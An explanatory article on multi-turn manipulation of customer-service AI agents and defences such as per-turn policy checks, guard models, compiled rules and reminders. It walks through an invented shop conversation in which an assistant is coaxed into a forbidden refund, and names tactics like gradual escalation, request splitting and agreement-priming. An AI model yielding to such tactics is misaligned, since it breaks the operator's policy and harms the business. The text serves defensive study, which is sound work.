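# Checking each request against policy and detecting drift in long conversations with AI agents

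## Why an agent's rules can weaken over a long conversation

An AI agent is a program built around a language model (a system that writes text by predicting what comes next) that can also act in other systems, for example by looking up an order, changing a booking or issuing a refund. Companies whose agents deal with customers give them written rules about what they may and may not do. People can sometimes talk an agent into breaking those rules over many messages, none of which looks wrong by itself. Some defences check each request separately against the written rules, so that nothing earlier in the conversation counts as permission. Others watch a stretch of recent conversation for warning signs, such as a steady change of subject or a series of small agreements that makes a later refusal awkward.

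Both kinds respond to how a chat agent gets from one message to the next. The model keeps no memory of the conversation between messages. When a new message arrives, the surrounding software puts together a text containing the rules, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model writes a reply to that text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless by default, and the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. Developers can also write the model's earlier replies in that history by hand, and the model will still continue from them.

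A turn is one user message plus the agent's reply and any actions it takes before the next message. Each time the model answers, it rereads the conversation history, which is all the earlier turns. The agent's policy is its written rules, which usually come at the top of the text the model reads.

### A shop, a refund and ten turns

An invented online shop has an assistant that handles returns. Its policy allows refunds only to the payment method the customer used for the order. The assistant can look up orders, add notes to them and issue refunds. Each such action in another system is a tool call, and the refund call includes an order number, an amount and a destination. A customer who paid 120 dollars by card for a coat has sent it back and wants the refund sent to a different account. The conversation, also invented, follows.

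| Turn | What the customer does | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the coat has arrived | Looks up the order and confirms |
| 2 | Asks how long refunds take | Explains |
| 3 | Asks where the money will go | Names the original card |
| 4 | Mentions that the card is now inconvenient | Sympathises |
| 5 | Asks whether the shop wants refunds to be easy for customers | Agrees |
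| 6 | Asks whether money on an awkward card is a poor result | Agrees |
| 7 | Asks for the refund to go to another account | Refuses and cites the rule |
| 8 | Asks again, with a new reason | Refuses, but concedes that an exception would be reasonable |
| 9 | Asks only for a note of the other account's details on the order | Adds the note |
| 10 | Asks the assistant to finish the refund with the details on the order | Refunds to the other account |

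Much like the shop's rule, the retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents, requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. *LedgerAgent* (2026) includes a trace of a task from the successor benchmark in which a customer returns a tablet bought with a gift card and asks for the $989.70 refund on a credit card. The agent offered to do this, and the customer confirmed. A policy layer outside the model then blocked the refund call before it ran and returned the reason to the model. Such a layer is a checker, a program or second model that passes or blocks a request, a reply or a tool call. The customer had only asked for the refund, so some of what looks like successful manipulation in tests may be ordinary mistakes by the agent.

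### How the history bears on the next answer

By turn ten, the shop model's input contains the refund rule once, near the top, followed by nine turns in which the assistant has sympathised, agreed, refused twice and written the other account onto the order. The history shows who wrote each message but doesn't mark any earlier reply as a mistake. A concession in turn eight therefore serves as evidence of what this assistant is willing to do, and the customer's framing (the card is a nuisance, exceptions are reasonable) as evidence about the situation.

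Experiments on ordinary accuracy support at least part of this account. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, gave four models real conversations with different amounts of the history left in. They found cases of what they call context pollution, in which errors and habits of style from a model's earlier replies carry over into later ones. One user asked for code that used a certain method of analysis and later told the model to use another method instead. With its old reply in the history, the model copied across a setting from the first method and introduced a bug; without the old reply it wrote correct code. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the effect as an inequality, for tasks that a user reveals bit by bit:

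p(correct | user's messages and assistant's replies) < p(correct | user's messages alone)

The explanation given there is that each reply reflects the assistant's understanding of the task at that moment, and later replies rely on that understanding even after the user has supplied enough to correct it. The effect is less clear in everyday conversations. When Huang and colleagues removed the assistant's earlier replies altogether, quality fell modestly, but one-sentence summaries of those replies often worked better than the full text. These experiments measure whether answers are right or good. It is reasonable to infer from them that a model relies on its own past concessions about a rule in the same way, but that inference needs its own evidence.

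Some of that evidence comes from the companies that build the models. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a statement about ChatGPT users in distress, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." OpenAI gave the example of a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. Anthropic reported something similar in its 2026 system card (the test report a company publishes with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model. In long conversations with simulated users, reviewers found that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn." They did not find the pattern pervasive, and the standing instructions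 on Anthropic's own chat site reduced it.

A model can score lower on whole conversations than on single messages without getting worse as a conversation goes on. In the same system card, on requests about suicide and self-harm without standing instructions, the model gave a harmless response to 99.3% of risky single messages but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 points) of long conversations. The two tests use different rubrics, and the second requires every reply in a conversation to pass. A hypothetical model that handles each turn properly 95% of the time, and never gets worse, would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting through ten turns without a slip.

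### Wearing down, or just more tries

That leaves two explanations for why long conversations go wrong. The history may make each new answer worse, or a persistent user may just get more chances. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which proposes a formula for scoring possible attacks, relies on an earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that attacks over many turns are roughly equivalent to repeated single attempts. The attacks' success rate follows the curve S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck), where k is the number of tries and A, B and c are constants fitted to the data. If every try succeeds with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the same curve with A and B equal to 1 and c equal to −ln(1 − p). If repeated chances are the explanation, a detector should mainly count attempts.

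A test on shop agents suggests that repetition is only part of the reason rules weaken. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retailer with 33 tools and a written policy that the agent can read and the customer cannot. A second model played the customer, using a cover story and a set of tactics that it adapted to the agent's replies, and always sought something the policy explicitly forbade. Six recent models failed between 28% and 48% of these tasks. Failures included conversations in which the agent took a forbidden action, but also those that ended with the wrong records, for instance because the agent stayed suspicious and refused the permitted alternative that the customer finally accepted.

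The researchers then had the customer complete an unrelated, legitimate task before starting the attack in the same chat. In their example, the customer first arranges for someone else to pick up an order, then asks for a gift-card balance to go to a new email address. The pickup gives no authority over the gift card. The average failure rate still rose from about 39% to 56%, with increases for all six models. The unrelated task gives the customer no extra try at the forbidden action, so repeated chances do not easily explain the rise. Length alone does not explain it either. For two models, spreading attacks over more, shorter turns made conversations about as long, but the agents failed 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% after a legitimate task. The gap remained when Hashemi Rad and colleagues weighted the 17 source scenarios equally. These results come from one simulated retailer,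 with models playing the customers. Still, they suggest that persistence gives a customer more tries and that a friendly history makes each try more likely to succeed.

### The patterns that defences look for

Defences target a handful of patterns, most of which appear in the shop conversation. Gradual escalation starts with something ordinary and moves towards the real aim in steps that each seem small compared with the last. *Crescendo*, a published attack of this type, reaches the harmful content only after building up enough shared context, according to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026). In the shop, the subject moves from a delivery to the timing of refunds, then to where refunds are sent, then to a different destination.

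A customer can also split one request into parts that are each harmless. Turns nine and ten do this, since neither a note on an order nor a request to finish a refund breaks a rule. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity, calls such cases mosaic attacks because the pieces together produce an outcome the rules disallow. Splitting a request does not guarantee success, and in the retail tests, spreading the same request over more, shorter turns did not by itself raise the failure rate of Mistral-Large-3, one of the two models for which the researchers compared the variants in detail.

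Turns five and six show agreement-priming, a series of small agreements that makes refusing the next request seem inconsistent. The remaining pattern is persistence after refusal, as in turn eight, where the customer repeats the old request with a new reason. The model may still grant a request it has refused, because it decides again at the next turn and its refusal is only one piece of text among many in the history.

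### Why a filter on the latest message passes every turn

Many filters for language models check one exchange at a time. Mishra and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, write this as G(tᵢ) = G(uᵢ, rᵢ), where the verdict on turn i depends only on that turn's user message u and reply r. They call such a filter stateless, and one whose verdict also depends on earlier turns stateful. Their opening example is a thirty-turn session with a company assistant in which no request is harmful and no reply breaks the rules, so every turn passes when checked alone. Yet by turn twenty-eight the assistant treats the user as a trusted insider, has revealed enough about a third person to violate that person's privacy, and is helping to plan something the company would prohibit. The example is hypothetical, and the paper tests its framework on synthetic conversations, but the argument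 does not depend on how often such sessions occur.

A still narrower filter, one that reads only the customer's latest message, passes all ten turns in the shop. Even at turn seven, which looks like the best place to catch the customer, the question is one that honest customers ask when their bank has closed their card, and the policy does not forbid it. The message at turn ten contains no account details and does not mention an exception. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters of this kind rest on the assumption that the current turn, perhaps with the reply before it, holds enough information to judge safety. That assumption fails when someone spreads an aim over many turns.

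A checker on the refund call would still block the refund at turn ten, because the destination in the call does not match the payment method on the order. This works because the shop's rule concerns one field in one action. Mishra and Naik describe a harder case in which an assistant rightly refuses to disclose an employee's home address but, over ten turns, mentions the employer, the neighbourhood, the usual commute time and a physical description. None of these disclosures is forbidden on its own, so only a checker with access to the earlier turns can assess them together.

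The history that contaminates the agent is thus also evidence for whoever is checking it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to recognise when earlier messages change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary alone. In the company's own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

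### Measuring a detector

Whatever a detector reads, it will miss some attacks and flag some honest customers. In the example below, which uses invented counts, a detector has scored each of 1,100 shop conversations as high, medium or low.

| Score | Attacks | Legitimate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 50 |
| Medium | 25 | 150 |
| Low | 15 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose the shop flags only the high scores. Recall, the share of real attacks that the detector flags, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate conversations that it flags, is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, is 60 out of 110, or about 55%. If the shop also flags the medium scores, recall rises to 85%, but the false-positive rate rises to 20% and precision drops to about 30%, because 200 of the 285 flagged conversations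 are legitimate. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Albrethsen and colleagues tested their detector on 210 attacks and 800 legitimate conversations, a much higher share of attacks than most shops would see.

Recall, false-positive rate and precision all change with the threshold, but ROC-AUC does not, because it measures only how well the scores rank conversations. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random legitimate conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Even with a ROC-AUC of about 0.86 for the invented table, no threshold catches 85% of attacks without flagging a fifth of honest customers.

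Any defence for the shop has to specify what the checker examines and what it compares that with. The checker could examine the newest message, the refund call, the last few turns, or the whole history, including the assistant's concessions. It could compare this with the written policy, the order record, or the start of the conversation.

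## Judging a request apart from its conversation

Per-turn policy re-evaluation means judging each new request or action afresh against the policy, without treating earlier turns as permission. In its strict form, the checker computes a verdict from three inputs:

v = J(x, P, F)

Here x is the current request or the tool call that the agent proposes, P is the policy, F is a set of independently verified facts, and v is either pass or block. The conversation history is not an input. If two customers make the same request with the same facts on record, the checker receives identical inputs, even if one customer asked immediately and the other spent nine turns appealing for sympathy.

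In the shop, x is a refund of 120 dollars to another account, P is the rule about payment methods, and F includes the card that paid for the coat. The checker should block the refund at turn seven and again at turn ten. A fact counts as verified only if it comes from a source that the customer cannot alter by talking to the assistant. The payment method on the order qualifies. The note from turn nine is in the same order record, but it is not verified because the assistant wrote it at the customer's request.

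Three other defences are easy to confuse with this one, but they read different things.

| Defence | What it reads | What it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General harm filter | The latest message, perhaps with the reply | Harm categories learned in training |
| Policy reminder | The whole history (the agent itself reads it) | The policy again, with no separate verdict |
| Whole-transcript judge | Every turn, including the persuasion | The policy |
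| Per-turn policy re-evaluation | The request or tool call, and verified facts | The policy |

A general harm filter would allow the refund, since paying a customer through another account is not harmful in itself. Most such filters also have no access to the shop's rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is never given the policy behind the labels. A policy reminder repeats the rule to the agent, but the agent still reads its own concessions alongside it. A judge that reads the whole transcript, like the model that checks actions in Policy-Guard, has more evidence but is exposed to the same persuasion as the agent.

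### Restating the request

At turn ten the customer asks the assistant to finish the refund with the details on the order. A checker that has not read the conversation cannot tell what this request means. In one design, a program or a model therefore reads the message first, with as much history as it needs, and rewrites it as a request that makes sense alone, such as "refund 120 dollars for this coat to an account that did not pay for it" (an invented example). The checker then receives only the rewritten request, the policy and the order record.

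*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) tests a related, more mechanical design. M2S stands for multi-turn to single-turn. A template copies the customer's messages, in order, into one prompt and leaves out the agent's replies. A guard model, which is a language model trained as a classifier, then labels the prompt safe or unsafe. Kim tried three layouts: a bulleted list, a numbered list, and Python code that stores each message as a variable. Because the template only copies text, the customer has no rewriter to persuade. But the guard model still reads all of the customer's arguments, even though the agent's concessions are removed.

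Kim mainly wanted to reduce the amount of text needed for training. A developer who trains a guard model on full conversations needs an example for every stage of each conversation, and each example repeats all the earlier turns, so the amount of text grows with the square of the number of turns. With one compressed prompt per conversation, it grows only in proportion to the number of turns. For a ten-turn conversation with messages and replies of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), Kim's formulas give 21,000 tokens for the full-conversation method and 1,000 for the compressed prompt. For the training set of 779 conversations, the totals were 15.7 million and 169,000 tokens, respectively.

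The effect on accuracy was much less regular. Kim trained three guard models and measured their recall on SafeDialBench, a benchmark of 2,037 multi-turn attack samples. Each figure below is the average of three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
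| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Compression helped one model in one layout and hurt everywhere else. Changing bullets to numbers lowered Qwen3Guard's recall by 60 points, which is hard to explain if the model was judging what the customer wanted. Its full-conversation figure is also odd, because it was exactly 54.9% in all three runs while the other models' figures varied. Kim gives no false-positive rate for this benchmark, so the 93.8% may have come with many false alarms. The only false-positive rates come from a smaller test with 102 attacks and 93 legitimate conversations. In a single training run on that test, LlamaGuard reached 98.0% recall and flagged one or two of the legitimate conversations. On SafeDialBench, however, the same model caught at most a quarter of the attacks.

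### Giving a second model a fresh context

In another design, the software opens a new call to a second model, gives it the policy and the request, and acts on the answer. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) includes a template for such a call, containing the policy, the user's prompt and an instruction to answer only "Safe" or "Unsafe". For Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, it uses a different instruction, to assess only the last user message in the text above. The model still sees any earlier messages in that text, and they can affect its answer, so the software must leave them out to give the model a fresh context.

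The second model has to apply rules it has never seen before. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose in October 2025, in two sizes, with weights anyone can download. It grew out of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. The model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and returns a label. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. The content can be one message or a full chat, so the developer decides whether to re-evaluate each turn or judge the whole transcript.

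OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the labels under every policy were right. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the larger model without the policy training. With one short policy on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot messages, the larger model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.3%. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning is slow and expensive. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews, and sometimes runs the review while the user is already reading the reply. A shop could not delay its review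 of refunds in this way, because the money would already be gone.

Several later models also read the operator's policy at run time:

- *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier with 2 billion parameters that skips the written reasoning to save time. It first finds the relevant branch in a tree of policies, which operators can edit without retraining, and then judges the action under those policies only.
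- Shieldstral, which *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests on social media posts, receives the full policy with a single question. Covering ten kinds of harm took ten calls per post.
- *DynaGuard* (2025) presents a guard model that also explains the violation, so that the agent can revise its reply.
- *RePolicy* (2026) lists IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 with DynaGuard as guards that apply criteria written by the user.

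The structure of a policy strongly affects how well such models apply it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, a policy has about 16 independent rules. The middle level adds exceptions that can excuse a violation and conditions that can create one. The top level expresses the whole policy in invented concepts, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned in training. The model must name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

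| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues' task is much harder than passing or blocking one refund, so a shop should not expect error rates this high. The drop in the second column still matters, because real customer-service policies are full of exceptions. The guard model recovers most of that loss when it judges one rule at a time. Part of the gain comes from the test setup, in which the model is given the parts of the policy relevant to each rule. The method also needs a separate call for every rule.

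A persuasive customer could also benefit from the pattern in these errors. Zhang and colleagues found that models often apply an exception because one phrase resembles its wording, and overlook other details that rule the exception out. If a shop's policy allowed a refund to another destination when the bank has closed the original card, a model might approve one just because the request mentioned a closed card.

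### Writing the rules as code

A few lines of code can enforce the shop's refund rule, and they involve no model that a user could persuade. Turning a long policy into a complete and correct set of such rules is harder. Tool-Guard has a model write guard code for each tool from the policy document. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) has a model translate each sentence of the policy into a rule built from a fixed list of conditions, then uses an ordinary program to check the result.

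Each rule records the tools it guards, the condition it tests and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds (for example, changing a flight while the ticket is basic economy). A "precondition" rule blocks a call until its condition holds (for example, making a booking until the customer confirms it). If the relevant fact is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through and a precondition rule blocks it, so Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions where the policy asks for confirmation or authorisation. Facts come only from tool results and the user's messages, not from what the agent says, so the shop assistant's remark at turn eight that an exception would be reasonable would have no effect.

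The translations needed repair. The model turned a sentence about authenticating the user at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. The checking program repaired rules like this by exempting the lookup tools, but it could not detect another mistake. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, and the model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rules over old conversations, where the ban would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

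They then tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and scored the agent with a separate, hand-written set of rules. The share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. Single-run task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% in the airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% in the retail tasks, but neither change was statistically significant. The benchmark's policies were not written in response to attacks, and its customers are mostly not trying to manipulate the agent, so these figures are weak evidence about deliberate persuasion.

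In retail, neither the compiled rules nor, at first, the hand-written rules used to score them covered where a refund may go. An audit found a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. When Yu and colleagues added a rule on refund destinations and one other to the scoring set, the measured violation rate with the defence in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. Those two rules accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations. Code gives the same result however a customer asks, so a call that breaks a missing rule gets through every time.

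### The argument for withholding the history

All three designs rest on an argument that runs as follows.

1. Manipulation works through accumulated context.
2. The checker does not see that context.
3. The right verdict depends only on the request, the policy and verified facts.
4. So manipulation cannot change the verdict.

Strictly, the first two premises are enough for the conclusion. The third is there to make the unchanging verdict correct, since a checker that blocked everything would also be immune to manipulation.

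The effect of a friendly first task on Hashemi Rad and colleagues' shop agents showed that accumulated context matters, but some persuasion fits into a single message. Kim's method adapts work by Ha and colleagues, who compressed multi-turn attacks into single prompts to attack models. According to Kim, the compressed versions often had higher success rates than the originals, by as much as 17.5 percentage points. The attacks therefore did not need the model's earlier replies to work.

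Repetition is also a problem for the first premise. If the checker is a model that sometimes errs, each rewording of a request gives the customer another chance to get it approved, and the checker sees only one version at a time.

### How the framing gets back in

The second premise is weakest in the restating design, because whoever rewrites the request has to read the history. At turn ten, for example, a rewriter might produce "complete the agreed exception refund to the customer's updated payment details" (also invented). Each phrase has some basis, since the assistant did concede that an exception would be reasonable and the order does now contain new details. The checker doesn't see the conversation, but it does read the rewriter's conclusion from it. Given the errors that Zhang and colleagues describe, "exception" is probably one of the words most likely to mislead the checker.

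Restating a request in a form with fixed fields removes most of the conversation's framing. A form that allows only the action, order number, amount and destination leaves no room for a reason or an adjective. The refund call already has this form, and it describes exactly what will happen, whereas any sentence about the request is an interpretation. This is a strong reason to judge the call rather than the wording when a request leads to a tool call. Requests for information or advice have no such form, so they have to be restated in prose.

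A checker that reads the customer's messages can also be influenced by them. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tries to make the model say "access granted" against its standing instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in about 73% of cases and the smaller in about 51%, and each did worse than the general-purpose model it was built from. OpenAI ran these tests with the models acting as chat assistants, which is not their intended use, so the figures do not measure how often content can influence a classifier's label.

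Code that extracts facts from a user's messages makes cruder mistakes. Yu and colleagues' rules for office tasks allowed the agent to delete a file only if the user had named it. In two test runs with malicious instructions planted in text the agent read, the rules allowed it to delete files 1 and 2 because those numbers appeared in a numbered list in the user's request.

### Requests that need their history

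The claim that the right verdict depends only on the request, the policy and verified facts is hard to apply to some ordinary requests. Suppose a shop has refunded one order to the gift card that paid for it, and the customer then says "do the same for the other order", which was paid for by credit card. Without the history, the checker can't tell what "the same" means. With it, the request becomes a refund to the gift card, which the shop's rule forbids for the second order. The earlier turn shows what the customer is asking for but doesn't give permission for it. The claim still holds if the agent works out what the customer means and the checker then compares the resulting refund call with the second order's own record.

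Yu and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. In one banking task, the customer asks the agent to "pay the bill, like last month", without naming a recipient. Progent, a defence that has a model draw up permissions from each request, could not determine the recipient from those words, and nine of its 16 failures came from this task. The rule in NOMOS allows payments only to recipients whom the account holder has named or who appear in the transaction history, and it stopped the attackers' payments. That history belongs to the bank, and nobody can rewrite it in conversation. But the rule also refused the legitimate payment when the account number appeared only in a bill. In a set of workplace-messaging tasks, where agents often act on names and links found in what they read, a broader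 rule of this kind cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%.

Consent is harder to check because it often appears only in an earlier turn. Many policies require a customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it, and a checker that sees only the proposed change cannot tell whether the customer did. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the confirmation rule produced 61% of all blocks in the airline tasks and 84% in retail. They record the customer's confirmation as a fact that the next change uses up, so a second change, or a second attempt after an error, needs a new confirmation. Whether one confirmation can cover several announced changes depends on how one reads the policy. If it can, the airline agent's violation rate without any defence is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

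A record of consent must also specify what the user consented to. One of the compiled AgentDojo rules checked only whether the user had requested some change. A user's request for an email satisfied it, and the agent then created a calendar event that an attacker wanted. Users can also withdraw consent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that must send nothing further once the user has revoked its access. A checker without the conversation history would be too permissive in that case.

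Some facts appear only in the conversation. A customer may say that a parcel arrived damaged or give a reason for cancelling a flight, and the shop or airline has no record to check this against. One of the clauses missing from Yu and colleagues' scoring rules covered which cancellation reasons insurance accepts, and a model that read the whole conversation flagged calls under that clause. The operator has to decide whether the customer's word is enough. If it is, the relevant statement should be added to the checker's verified facts, labelled as a claim. If it isn't, the checker should ask for evidence. The checker can't automatically trust such statements, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated attackers also relied on verbal authorisation and on claims that the company's records were out of date.

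With these changes, the premise is that the right verdict depends on the request, the policy, and a record of relevant events, some of which happened in the conversation. This is more plausible, but the customer can now influence the record, to an extent that depends on who writes it. Recording the confirmation of one named change is fairly safe, but recording that "the customer has good reasons" would let the whole conversation influence the verdict again.

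Harm that builds up from individually permitted actions can be handled the same way if someone knows in advance what to count. *What Can Be Enforced?* describes a daily cap on the total that an assistant may transfer to any one recipient. A checker that sees each transfer alone will pass any number of small ones, a weakness that *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) calls temporal amnesia. Software can fix this by keeping a running total and giving it to the checker as a verified fact, so the checker doesn't have to read the dialogue. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a similar method for confidential data. The system records how sensitive the session has become, never lowers that level, and checks each new tool call against it.

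No such counter exists for Mishra and Naik's example of the home address that leaks out piece by piece. A policy could forbid each detail, but it would then refuse many harmless questions. Otherwise, someone has to look at the details together. Adding up suspicion turn by turn does not help when every turn looks innocent. *Peak + Accumulation* reports 0% recall when its scoring formula, which matches suspicious phrases, was applied to gradual attacks in deliberately innocuous language. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), OpenAI's existing safeguards for some business customers evaluated requests individually, and its new system for them also looks for patterns across related interactions.

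## Policy reminders and checks on an agent's actions

A shop that wants its policy to apply at every turn can repeat the policy to the agent before each reply, or have a separate checker approve each tool call before it runs. A reminder requires little more than some extra text and can influence everything the agent writes, including advice and promises, but the agent still makes the decision. A checker on tool calls doesn't affect what the agent tells the customer, but it can stop a refund that the agent has already agreed to.

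### Drift that settles at a level

Reminders make sense if a model moves away from its instructions gradually and repetition can bring it back. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured this movement by comparing each model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which also received the original goal. Both models read the same conversation. At every turn the researchers compared the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next tokens. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ:

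D(t) = KL(q(t) ‖ p(t))

Here q(t) is the tested model's set of probabilities at turn t, and p(t) is the reference model's. A common expectation is that D keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. Dongre and colleagues propose that it settles around a level instead, and they describe the change from one turn to the next as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where g is the model's systematic tendency to drift, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder, which is zero at turns without one. If g is positive when divergence is low and negative when it is high, divergence moves towards the level where g is zero.

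As an invented example in this model, suppose g(D) = 4 − 0.5D and nothing is random. Divergence starts at 0, rises to 4, 6 and 7, and approaches 8. If a reminder removes 1 at every turn, divergence settles at 6 instead. A single reminder of the same size lowers divergence from 8 to 7, but divergence then climbs to 7.5 and 7.75 and back toward 8. Reminders therefore have to continue for as long as the conversation does, and they reduce drift without eliminating it.

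The experiments give fairly good support to the idea that divergence levels off. When Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B played customers in τ-bench, their divergence from the reference stayed within a narrow band. Reminding them of the customer's goal at turns four and seven lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%. It also raised the average scores another model gave their replies for fitting the customer's profile and goal, from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. In some cases drift resumed after a reminder, as the equation predicts.

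The estimates of the level itself are weaker. The researchers fitted a line, a + bD, to the change in divergence at each turn, where D is the current divergence, and took −a/b as the level. With reminders, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version. Half of the fitted slopes b are very close to −1, which means divergence at one turn does not help predict divergence at the next. Numbers that vary at random around an average would give the same slope, so the fit doesn't show that anything pulls a drifting model back. For the smaller Llama with reminders, b is −2.4. Taken literally, a slope below −2 makes each deviation larger than the one before, so that model would have no level to settle at.

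A separate writing task came closer to persuasion than the τ-bench runs, in which nobody tried to talk the models out of their goals. It set fixed constraints, such as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, and then made a conflicting request at each turn. In the published example, which had a 130-word limit, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 170 and 160 words at turns two and three, then 125 after a reminder at turn four. So a reminder can get a model to follow a simple rule again. The shop's refund rule is just as simple, but a customer who wants an exception also gives reasons to think the rule does not apply.

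### When the policy is in front of the model

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in simulated customer service against users who planned their attacks around the policy. Policy reminders lowered the rate of violations, but attackers who had four tries still succeeded in more than 80% of cases. Repeating a rule helps a model that has lost track of it more than a model that knows the rule but misjudges whether the facts satisfy it. This may be why re-sending the full policy did not help the shop agents that Hashemi Rad and colleagues attacked after a friendly first task.

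*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates that kind of misjudgment in an experiment where a model controlled a front door's smart lock and answered requests from other software agents. Each request was a single message, so the model could not lose track of the policy over a long conversation. Some messages added an unverified claim, for instance that the resident was at home. The full policy listed seven conditions, including a valid permission in the requesting agent's name and a sensor reading, less than 30 seconds old, showing that the resident was present. The model also had a tool for looking up the current facts.

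The researchers ran four families of open-weight models, two of them with and without written reasoning. Each of the six configurations faced 60 situations in which the policy forbade unlocking, once with a bare request and once with a claim attached, and 60 in which the policy allowed it. With no rule, the models unlocked the door in 87% of the forbidden cases, and with a one-line instruction to confirm that the resident was home, they did so in 91%. The table gives the results for two stronger defences. In one, the model controlling the lock had the full policy in its prompt. In the other, a model received the policy, the facts and the message in a separate call and answered only "allow" or "deny".

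| Model | Policy in prompt: forbidden requests granted | Policy in prompt: legitimate requests not completed | Separate checker: forbidden requests allowed | Separate checker: legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 26.7% | 0% | 4.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 31B with reasoning | 12.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 8.3% | 31.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 27B with reasoning | 6.7% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
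| Mistral Small 24B | 88.3% | 0% | 47.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 1.7% |
| Mean | 25.4% | 17.2% | 17.8% | 8.6% |

With the policy in the prompt, the means of 25% and 17% describe none of the models well. The 17% comes entirely from two of the six configurations, and the other four completed every legitimate request. Llama often stated that all the checks had passed and then stopped without unlocking the door. Its low attack rate was also misleading, because it rose when the researchers let the models vary their answers from run to run. Llama then completed far more legitimate requests, but it also granted 61% of the forbidden requests that came with a claim, up from 15%. For both Llama and Mistral, the verdict on 26 of the 60 forbidden situations changed between runs.

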